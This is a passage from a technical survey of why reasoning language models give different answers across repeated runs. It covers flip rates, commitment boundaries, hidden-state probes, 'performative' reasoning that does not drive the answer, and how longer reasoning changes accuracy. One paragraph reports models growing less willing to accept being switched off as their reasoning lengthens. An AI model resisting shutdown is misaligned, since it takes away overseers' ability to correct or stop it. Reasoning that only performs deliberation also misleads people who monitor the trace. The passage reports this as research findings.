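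The first version, from December 2025, covered 11 strategies, four models and seven tasks, with 10 runs of each combination. The latest version has 10 strategies, 12 models and six tasks, with up to 30 runs. The models include DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks are arithmetic puzzles, university science, coding, questions that combine facts from several documents, a very difficult expert exam and sonnet writing. Each task has 50 to 109 items.

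The paper's first version reported that clearer prompts and more robust answer extraction reduced the variation between runs. In the latest version, these changes raised the average score of all ten strategies but left the variation about the same.

Three measures describe the variation. Run Deviation is the average distance between a run's score, x_i, and the mean score for that model and task, μ, as a share of the mean:

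$$\text{Run Deviation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|x_i-\mu|}{\mu}.$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Low scores inflate this measure. A one-point difference from the mean is a deviation of 50 per cent when the mean is 2, but 1.25 per cent when the mean is 80.

Run Noise avoids this problem by putting all tasks on a common scale. It expresses each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the task's average over all models and runs. Run Noise is the variance of these numbers across a model's runs on one task, averaged over all tasks. Global Noise is the variance over all tasks and runs together, so it mostly reflects uneven ability across tasks. A model that always scores 90 on coding and 10 on sonnets would have high Global Noise and no Run Noise.

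All three measures describe scores rather than individual answers, but the flip rate formula can roughly convert a score's standard deviation into a flip rate. Ten combinations of model and task had a standard deviation of at least 4 points. On a task with 100 questions, that corresponds to a flip rate of at least 32 per cent, if the questions vary independently.

Variation of this size can reverse the ranking of two systems. If their true averages are 3 points apart and each has a standard deviation of 4 points, the worse system scores higher in about 30 per cent of single-run comparisons. On HotpotQA, the multi-document task, Potamitis and colleagues found that the best strategy won 77 per cent of single-run comparisons and the best model won 88 per cent; the rest were ties or losses.

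In an analysis of individual items from the comparison of models, differences between whole runs, which would raise or lower results on all questions together, explained only 0.6 per cent of the variance. Another 26.7 per cent remained unexplained, which includes changes in single answers and anything else the analysis left out. This fits the pattern of steady scores and changing answers, but it does not show why the answers change. Each question gets its own random draws, so random slips, a choice between methods and an unsettled belief would all look the same here. Potamitis and colleagues leave variation within single problems to future work.

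For three strategies tested on GPT-4.1 nano, scores generally varied about as much between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Scores varied less for larger models than for smaller ones from the same family, such as GPT-5 mini compared with GPT-5 nano.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Part of that advantage comes from higher accuracy alone. If a model's chance of answering correctly rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the flip rate falls from 48 to 18 per cent. This also complicates any test of whether reasoning makes answers steadier.

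Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with and without long reasoning and found that reasoning raised both accuracy and consistency, but they measured consistency across paraphrases rather than reruns. Althoubi repeated identical prompts with reasoning on and off, but to test whether wrong answers matched, not how often answers changed.

A controlled comparison would run the same weights many times with reasoning on and off, with a token limit high enough for every trace to finish, and compare disagreement on questions where accuracy is similar. This can be difficult with hosted models because users may not be able to turn reasoning off. In *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026), a study of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kassis requested the lowest reasoning setting, but the usage logs still recorded reasoning tokens. The effect of reasoning on the disagreement rate therefore remains uncertain.

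### Failures that look like disagreement

Question difficulty and answer format affect how often runs disagree, even when every run finishes properly. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time on each question has a flip rate of 9.5 per cent, and one that is right half the time has a flip rate of 50 per cent. A harder test can therefore make the same model look less consistent. The flip rate is zero on questions the model never solves, even if every run gives a different wrong answer.

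The disagreement rate expected from guessing depends on the answer format. A rate of 0.5 is what pure guessing would produce on a true-or-false question, but it indicates considerable agreement when the answer can be any number.

Attempts that end before the model answers add another kind of variation. Kassis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 60 bioinformatics problems, once with a short general prompt and once with a long description of a bioinformatician's work, in each of three runs. The solve rate with the long prompt was 11.7, 18.3 and 0.0 percentage points lower than with the short one. Each attempt was limited to 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes and scored zero if it reached either limit before the model answered. This happened in 61 of 180 attempts with the short prompt and 88 of 180 with the long one.

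Among attempts that finished in the first run, the solve rates were almost identical, at 87.8 and 87.9 per cent, so much of the difference between prompts came from whether the model finished in time. Kassis cautions that this does not prove equal reasoning quality, since the prompt affects which attempts finish. Dropping unfinished runs from a disagreement count could bias the count in a similar way, because long traces may be more common on hard questions or with certain methods.

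Failed connections can have the same effect. On SuperGPQA, a large multiple-choice test, the first pass returned a correct answer on 54.0 per cent of items with the short prompt and 71.6 per cent with the long one. After Kassis repeated the failed calls, those figures rose to 71.4 and 72.2 per cent.

A model may also reach an answer but not write it in a form that the scoring software can read. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a version of gpt-oss trained to reason in Greek did so, but in 70 per cent of cases it omitted the answer line that the scorer looked for. Further training on the format reduced this to 26 per cent. If a model always reaches answer A but omits the answer line in one run out of ten, software that counts a missing line as a separate answer will give a disagreement rate of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1², or 0.18, when the true rate is zero.

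*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 14 models on programming games with unfamiliar instruction sets and limited each output to 4,096 tokens, even for reasoning models. On one game, SIC-1, the software could not parse 89 per cent of first attempts. In some outputs on another game, the model put its reasoning where the program should have been.

In ISA-Bench's main evaluation, Gemma-4 31B solved 13 of the 31 SIC-1 tasks within five attempts. In three repeat evaluations, it solved an average of 2.7, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain this gap, so something about the set-up probably differed.

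Failures can also create false agreement. In ReasonBENCH, one tree-search strategy scored at or near zero on three tasks where other strategies using the same model scored between 5 and 47 per cent. Potamitis and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in answer format. A system that never produces a readable answer gets the same score on every run, even if its reasoning traces reach different conclusions. Researchers can distinguish failed runs from disagreement by reporting the share of missing answers alongside the disagreement rate among completed runs.

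## When in a run the answer is settled

If the prompt alone fixes a model's answer, repeated runs should agree, and the reasoning trace doesn't affect the answer. If the answer forms during the reasoning, random sampling along the way can determine it. Knowing when the answer settles therefore shows where to look for the cause of disagreement between runs.

Runs on the same prompt are essentially identical until the model samples its first token, so a measurement taken before that point gives the same prediction for all of them. If 70 per cent of runs on a question reach one answer and 30 per cent reach another, this prediction can be right for at most 70 per cent of runs. If predictions made this early are nearly always right on some set of questions, runs must rarely disagree on those questions.

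### Cutting a trace and forcing an answer

Interrupting the model is one way to find out when its answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. At each cut they add the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", so the model has to answer at once. They take its most probable answer and measure confidence by the probability of that answer's first token. They also force an answer with no reasoning as a baseline.

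Forcing an answer at the cut differs from resampling, in which the model continues to reason from there. Suppose the cut comes just after the model has set up the right equation but before it has solved it. Nearly all continuations might reach the right answer, so resampling would place the commitment point here. A forced answer might still be wrong, in which case the forcing method would place the commitment point later.

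If p_i is the confidence after sentence i, Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

If confidence starts at 0.20 and then goes to 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the boundary is the third sentence. The formula finds a boundary in every trace, even when confidence rises evenly, so the evidence for a sharp transition is the size of the jump. In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 benchmark, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. They also dropped traces in which the model was already right without reasoning.

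### Before and after the boundary

Most gpt-oss-20b traces began with no confident answer. Many then went straight to the final answer, but others first passed through "mid-guesses", which are confident forced answers that differ from the final answer. Traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without.

Different traces of the same problem often had the same mid-guesses. In a typical pair of traces, 71 per cent of the distinct guesses appeared in both. This could mean that runs choose among the same few candidates, which would be evidence against random slips. But some mid-guesses are only intermediate results. Gemma-4-26B, for example, gave 21 when interrupted on the way to 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. Two runs that use the same correct method would share such numbers.

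After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its no-reasoning and full-reasoning levels in every trace. Sentences opened with "wait", "but" or "check" about as often after the boundary as before it, so the wording did not show this change. Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

They tested this on gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 by shifting some of the numbers by up to 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of cases if the changes came after the boundary and in 61 per cent if they came before. When they changed half, the figures were 72 and 27 per cent. The comparison is uneven because they deleted everything after the boundary when they altered the earlier part, which left no later text to correct the errors. The later text also has some influence,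 since corrupting it changed up to 28 per cent of answers.

Some of that influence may come from copying. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct worked solutions that ended with a wrong answer line. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in all 200 cases, though a 32-billion-parameter model did so in only 1 per cent. If gpt-oss-20b sometimes copies answers this way, changing the answer stated in the later text could change the final answer without affecting any reasoning. The boundary may then often be the sentence where the model first writes the result, since the model can copy it from there when forced to answer.

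The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family. Across four benchmarks, it came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens for Gemma-4-26B and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that problem difficulty matters less than model family. However, harder problems usually produce longer traces, so the same percentage can fall at a much later token, after many more random draws.

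### How short a prefix is enough

Difficulty has a clearer effect in Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, who looked for the shortest prefix from which a forced answer is correct. They gave four reasoning models 60 school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, with three runs each, and analysed the 1,880 correct traces. A step was usually a paragraph or part of one. If a trace has N steps and the first k* are enough, its redundancy is

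$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

A 20-step trace that needs only its first four steps to settle the answer has a redundancy of 80 per cent. Average redundancy was between 61 and 93 per cent in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. In six of them, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the traces. The first step was also enough in one 86-step trace, while a 45-step trace needed every step.

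On MATH-500, redundancy fell from the easiest problems (level 1) to the hardest (level 5), and the number of steps needed rose steeply:

| Model | Redundancy, level 1 | Redundancy, level 5 | Steps needed, level 1 | Steps needed, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 58.9% | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 84.7% | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73.1% | 46.1% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.9% | 82.6% | 1.0 | 30.5 |

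These figures probably make answers seem settled earlier than they are. Zhai and colleagues count the first prefix that gives the correct answer, even if the model would answer wrongly after the next step. They also don't report testing the model with no reasoning, so a model that could answer from the question alone would appear to need one step. Scalena and colleagues excluded such cases. Zhai and colleagues also leave out wrong runs, although whenever two runs give different answers to one of these problems, at least one of them is wrong.

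A second test suggests that many models did not get the answer from the partial trace. When GPT-4o mini had to answer from the same partial traces, the apparent redundancy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500 fell from 91 to 31 per cent. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style, but the gap could also arise because Qwen3 was solving the problem directly from the question.

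Garcia found almost the opposite with two small models that had no long-reasoning training. Each model solved 200 GSM8K problems step by step, and Garcia cut its solutions off after each step and asked it for the answer. Of the problems each model eventually solved, Qwen2.5-3B could answer 3.5 per cent after the first step and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 4.1 per cent, or about four problems each. The 3B model's accuracy was 2 per cent after one step, 14 per cent after two, 27 per cent after three and 56 per cent at the end.

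Part of the contrast comes from what counts as a step. R1-Distill-7B, which is about the same size as Garcia's larger model, averaged only 5.5 steps on GSM8K, and the part of its reasoning it needed contained about 31 per cent of the words. One step could therefore include a lot of calculation. The other models Zhai and colleagues tested were much larger and may have been able to solve school problems with little or no written work.

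Zhai and colleagues attribute the surplus reasoning to training that rewards correct answers and ignores length. In their mathematical model, a problem needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They conclude that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal, but this requires the further assumption that the model cannot tell for certain when it has solved the problem. Without that assumption, the model could stop as soon as it had K successes and always earn the reward, after K/p attempts on average (six, if K is 3 and p is one half). With it, the argument is plausible, because another check might help and the training does not penalize extra length.

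### Reading the answer from hidden states

The second method examines the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, without changing the trace. Researchers record the hidden states along the traces of many finished runs, together with each run's final answer. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the hidden states up to a given point, and test it on new questions. If the probe predicts well at some point in a trace, the hidden states up to that point contain information about the answer, although the model may not be using it.

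In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Probes that used a single token performed near chance, so the team used a probe that learns which tokens in the prefix to weight most heavily. They compared it with forced answers and with a monitor, a separate language model that judged whether the partial trace had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative"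 reasoning.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The contrast between the two benchmarks was very large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for gpt-oss-120b.

The gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond is compatible with the sharp boundaries that Scalena and colleagues found, partly on the same benchmark, because the curves in *Reasoning Theater* are averages over many questions. If every trace jumps from no answer to a firm one, but each at a different point, the average still rises smoothly.

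In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, sentences that reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization were about half as common in the 215 traces with steady high confidence as in the rest. Within a trace, however, these sentences did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, which fits the finding that "wait" appears equally often before and after the commitment boundary. Frequent doubts suggest that a question was difficult for the model, but a single "wait" doesn't show that the answer is still open.

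### Decisions before any reasoning

Some choices are predictable before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained simple probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. They used the hidden state just before the first reasoning token in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Given one prompt that led to a tool call and one that did not, the probe scored the first higher more than 90 per cent of the time in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and more than 95 per cent in three.

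The probes' accuracy fell early in the trace, then recovered to almost 100 per cent by the end. The first and last predictions matched in over 80 per cent of cases. In the rest, either the first prediction was wrong or the reasoning changed the decision.

A probe could predict the outcome accurately without detecting a decision. Some prompts in one benchmark list no tools, and others list tools that do not fit the request. A probe that recognised such prompts would do so even if the model made its choice later.

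To test for a causal role, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average hidden state for prompts that led to tool calls and subtracted the average for prompts that did not. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's hidden states to encourage a tool call, or subtracted it to discourage one. They report that this steering reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With reasoning on and steering at its strongest, the range was 11 to 79 per cent. Steering in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions.

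In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

The result shows that the direction affects the choice, but it doesn't show that the choice comes before the reasoning, because the researchers steered the model throughout the response as well as on the prompt. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning on. On one benchmark, the strongest steering toward tool calls reversed 62 per cent of decisions with reasoning and 29 per cent without. If the prompt had already fixed the decision, reasoning should not have made this much difference. The effect of steering may have built up over the trace, much as the influence of a hint did when Macar and colleagues transplanted partial traces.

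### The answer or the next word

A probe may also detect an answer only because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning with its built-in thinking mode off. In traces that had not yet mentioned the right candidate, they chose the token just before the model first named a wrong one. At that token, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer.

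The first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent for guessing. The second was right 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent for guessing. Near the end of the response, accuracy for the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it and 85.7 per cent one token before. A researcher who used only the final-answer probe could mistake this late rise for the point when the answer was settled.

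In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from before another candidate's name. The model then named the second candidate in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent.

The same paper contains a result that supports *Reasoning Theater*. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next option the trace would mention. Even before the trace had referred to any option letter, the probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent, so it wasn't simply solving the questions. Han and colleagues changed the model, task, probe and positions together, so they cannot say which change reversed the result.

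Researchers can use the model's own probabilities, without a probe, to check when an answer is settled. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple yes-or-no questions in a format that delayed the verdict. At every token before the verdict, they computed the model's probabilities for yes and no. They counted the answer as settled once the eventual answer had at least 88 per cent of the combined probability and stayed ahead until the verdict.

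On average, the answer settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. It settled about 26 tokens into the response when the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, and after about five tokens when it had to say whether one sum was larger than another. The model was always right on the first task and right 84 per cent of the time on the second. Some of its wrong answers also settled early, so an answer that settles early isn't necessarily well founded.

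### Why task and difficulty matter

Most of these results are consistent with each other if the timing depends on how hard a question is for the model. A large model can often recall a fact or recognise a missing tool directly from the prompt, but it has to work through a calculation with several dependent steps before it has an answer. Boppana and colleagues found support for this in DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its outputs. On the same MMLU questions, the probe did well from the start with the 671-billion-parameter model but began near chance with the 1.5-billion version. Han and colleagues tested a 7-billion version, and their probe was barely above its baseline a quarter of the way through the trace, although it was also a weaker kind of probe.

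Disagreement between runs should then occur mostly on questions the model cannot answer from the prompt alone, where the answer may stay open for thousands of tokens that each run samples differently. A researcher could test this directly by making the model answer before any reasoning, many times per question with random sampling, and comparing the spread of answers with that of complete runs. If the forced answers already split 70–30, the split reflects an unsettled preference that the reasoning did not resolve. If the forced answers all agree but the complete runs do not, the reasoning created the disagreement.

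An answer that settles late may reflect either a slip or a change of method, and telling which requires looking at the content of the trace. In one trace in *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. It first leaned toward the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. A run that never considered the difference would probably have kept the first answer, with no slip in its reasoning about Python 2.

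## How answers change as reasoning gets longer

Before a model settles on an answer, further reasoning can improve the answer or make it worse. Some researchers report that longer reasoning raises accuracy and others that it lowers accuracy, often because they compare different things. Some compare a larger reasoning budget with a smaller one, each fixed before the run. Others run the same question many times under the same settings and compare the longer runs with the shorter ones. One can also compare earlier and later answers within a single trace.

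### Why the comparisons can disagree

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times. In 70 runs it finds a good method and finishes after 5,000 tokens, and 63 of these runs (90 per cent) are right. In the other 30 it takes a wrong turn and writes 15,000 tokens, and 12 of these runs (40 per cent) are right. If the model had been made to answer after 5,000 tokens in those 30 runs, only 6 would have been right.

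The long runs were much less accurate than the short ones, but letting them continue doubled their accuracy. Raising the limit from 5,000 to 15,000 tokens increased the number of right answers from 69 to 75. It therefore makes sense to set the higher limit but prefer a short run when choosing among finished ones.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that results are hard to compare when researchers report different uses of computation under a single "budget". This is because extending one trace, voting over several and searching through partial traces fail in different ways.

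### Tasks on which more reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. A second version uses snippets of Python code as distractors. The other main tasks were predicting students' grades from their habits and solving zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who has which property.

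The researchers compared runs of different lengths in two set-ups. In the controlled set-up, they requested a reasoning budget, either by including a number of tokens and a phrase such as "think harder" in the prompt or by using the low, medium and high settings built into OpenAI's models. In the natural set-up, the prompt mentioned no budget. The researchers drew five runs per question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy at each rank across all questions. Each rank includes one run from every question, so the longer runs cannot be less accurate merely because more of them come from hard questions.

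Claude Opus 4's accuracy on counting tasks with probability distractors fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 85 to 90 per cent in both set-ups. With Python distractors and a requested budget, it fell to about 80 per cent. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five probability distractors fell from 70 to 30 per cent in the natural set-up, but not when the researchers requested more reasoning. If length alone caused the errors, requesting more reasoning should have caused them too, but this was a weak test because the requests changed the actual length only modestly. Getting caught up in a distractor may both lengthen R1's reasoning and lead it to a wrong answer.

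OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy with Python distractors rose with the requested effort. It had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes. In one example, o3 was told that in a room of n people there is a 50.7 per cent chance that two share a birthday, and was asked how many rooms there are. With the controlled budgets, o3 did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

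On zebra puzzles, Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate in their longest natural runs than in their shortest. As the requested budget grew, Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered, while o3 improved on the largest puzzles. In the shortest natural runs, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tested many hypotheses and kept doubting deductions they had already made. This suggests that the runs differed more in their lines of reasoning than in scattered slips.

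A few examples can remove the effect in the grades task. Without examples, Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it did not reason, and these have a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. As its reasoning budget grew, it relied more on sleep and stress, and its errors increased. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, predictions were more accurate and nearly every model performed about equally well at every reasoning length. Accuracy also stayed high on ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, so inverse scaling depends on the task.

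Longer reasoning can also shift answers to questions that have no agreed right answer. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would object to being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 per cent and R1's hardly changed. Sonnet 4's answer at one reasoning budget is therefore a poor guide to its answer at another.

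Results from 2026, on other tasks, are more favourable to long reasoning. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests forecasts of world events, ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its effort settings. Accuracy rose up to the "high" setting and then levelled off. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so the gain may have come partly from extra information. On tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that requesting more effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks, and it attributes harm from long reasoning to highly complex tasks. In the counting results, by contrast, long reasoning did harm even though the underlying question was very simple. It is unclear whether the newest models would still lose accuracy on the distractor tasks.

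### Short and long runs of the same question

A different group of studies leaves the budget alone and compares finished runs. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, ran four models 20 times on each question. On 90 problems from three mathematics competitions, choosing the shortest run for each problem gave the best accuracy and choosing the longest gave by far the worst:

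| Model | Shortest run | Random run | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The evidence against the longest runs is stronger than the evidence for the shortest. Each problem counts for 1.1 points here, so QwQ-32B's gain from the shortest run is two problems, while its loss from the longest is about eleven. The researchers left out runs that hit the token limit during reasoning, so unfinished runs do not explain the loss.

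Hard questions still needed more reasoning. When Hassid and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into thirds by success rate, the correct runs of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third and 14,400 on the hardest. Within the middle third, correct runs averaged 10,900 tokens and incorrect ones 17,300. When all the questions are pooled, long answers are therefore often wrong partly because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors. One exception to the pattern within thirds was the hardest science questions, where correct runs were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer.

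Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty more thoroughly. They generated 16 traces per question from ten models, subtracted each question's average length and accuracy from the values for its traces, and correlated the differences. Shorter traces were more accurate for most models on both mathematics and science. The relation was strongest on harder mathematics problems and mixed on easy ones.

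For every model except Claude 3.7, the 16 traces were generated at four different temperatures. This is a weakness because a higher temperature might make traces both longer and less accurate, which would produce the same correlation. Temperature differences cannot explain the results of Hassid and colleagues, who used a single temperature.

Very short runs can also be less accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each run's length relative to the correct runs on the same question. On questions that the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct run, and lower for shorter or longer runs. Length made little difference on questions that were easy for the model or far too hard for it. Repeated runs are most likely to disagree in correctness on the questions that the model only sometimes solves.

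### Making a model continue

Researchers can also lengthen a trace that the model was about to end. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) replaced the end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait" and let the model continue, repeating this several times. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980 tokens.

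Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is an illusion produced by more varied answers. In their mathematical model, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve, and the reward for an answer follows another. If d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and v is the sum of their variances, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}.$$

If the two centres are 3 units apart and the reward curve has a variance of 1, the average reward is 0.030 when the answers have a variance of 1. With the average answer unchanged, the average reward rises to 0.081 at an answer variance of 8, because more answers land near the target. It falls to 0.059 at a variance of 35, because many answers land far away on either side.

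This shows that greater variety could make scores rise and then fall, but the explanation fits mathematics problems badly. Nearly correct answers get no credit on those problems, and if the answers of a model that is right 82 per cent of the time only became more varied, it would usually get fewer right. The early gain more likely comes from the model correcting its mistakes.

The measurements of variety are also hard to interpret. After each "Wait", the researchers sampled several answers from the same trace and calculated their entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 when every answer is the same. On the MATH-500 benchmark, entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0 while accuracy fell from 83.2 to 78.3 per cent. At that accuracy, an entropy of 3.0 is too high to come from differences between final answers alone. Even if it was measured in bits, the common unit that implies the least spread, the model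 would have to give more than 1,000 different wrong answers per question. The figure probably includes differences in how the model worded its final response.

Because the answers all followed one trace, the entropy also doesn't measure disagreement between fresh runs. It doesn't separate scattered errors from repeated ones either, as error incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance between runs) would. Accuracy clearly fell, but this shows the effect of repeatedly telling a small model to wait after it had tried to finish. The word "wait" may itself suggest that the answer was wrong.

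### Answers that change within a trace

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) asked how often a model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. Like Zhai and colleagues, they made the model answer from each prefix of a finished trace to find where it first answered correctly, but they also tested the empty prefix (no reasoning) and kept traces that ended in a wrong answer. They call reasoning past the first correct answer "harmful overthinking" if the trace ends in a wrong answer, and only "verbose" if the answer stays correct.

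Most of their tests used questions with images, but they also tested two models on text. The columns give percentages of questions:

| Model and test | Right with no reasoning | Right at the end | Right at some point | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
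| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

In the same figures, Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA rose by 18.8 percentage points between the empty prefix and the end of reasoning, so at least that share of questions went from wrong to right. The minimum is 33.3 per cent for Qwen3 on AIME and about 27 to 28 per cent for InternS1 on either test. These gains are about as large as the losses or larger, even though losses are easier to count: a correct answer at any of a hundred or more prefixes can lead to a loss, while the minimum for gains uses only wrong answers at the empty prefix.

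A forced answer can also be right by luck. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that changes its guess several times will often guess the correct one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck would make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. In their image tests it was less common, at 11 per cent against 24 per cent. This comparison is not decisive because the two formats contain different questions. The AIME results are better evidence because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but the test is small.

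The paper also reports that a trace that has reached a correct answer has about a 20 per cent chance of still being correct 100 steps later. Traces in the image tests averaged only about 4 to 46 steps, depending on the model and benchmark. Those that last 100 steps after first reaching a correct answer are therefore unusual, and probably come mostly from questions the model found hard. The figure doesn't show that an ordinary trace would lose its correct answer if it continued that long.

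Stopping when the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps halved the length of the traces but lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent. Some of the reasoning it cut off must have corrected wrong answers that had held for five steps. The researchers also report that this rule raised harmful overthinking from 10.1 to 18.4 per cent, but these figures are inconsistent. They imply that the share of questions answered correctly at some point rose from 76.6 to 82.7 per cent, and cutting traces short cannot add correct answers to them.

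Answers change far less once the model has stated one on its own. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) extracted the candidate answers that eight reasoning models stated in their traces, using 3,427 runs per model on five mathematics tests. After the first stated answer, more than 90 per cent of reasoning segments kept the same answer, and mostly fewer than 2 per cent changed it from wrong to right. Accuracy still rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first stated answer and the final one, so more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The reasoning after the first stated answer used 17 to 48 per cent of all tokens.

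The two studies count different events. A forced answer may be only a guess partway through the reasoning that the model would never have given unprompted. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, each reversed within a few steps. A stated answer usually comes near or after the point where the model commits to an answer.

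*FoE* (2026) reports less favourable results for later attempts. A model's later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in at most 2.0 to 7.1 per cent of cases, and replaced a correct one with a wrong answer in up to 18.8 per cent. These are the highest rates among many combinations of model and test, and they apply to different groups of runs, so they do not show that later attempts do more harm than good overall.

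The causes of lost answers suggest that the losses are not purely random. In the image tests, a separate language model classified the errors made between the last correct prefix and the end of the reasoning. Calculation errors, including arithmetic, were not the largest category for any model on any benchmark. Unsupported conclusions and misreadings of the image were more common. A model that replaces a correct answer with an unsupported conclusion may not have had a stable answer to begin with, but the classification cannot show this.

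### Whether length causes the errors

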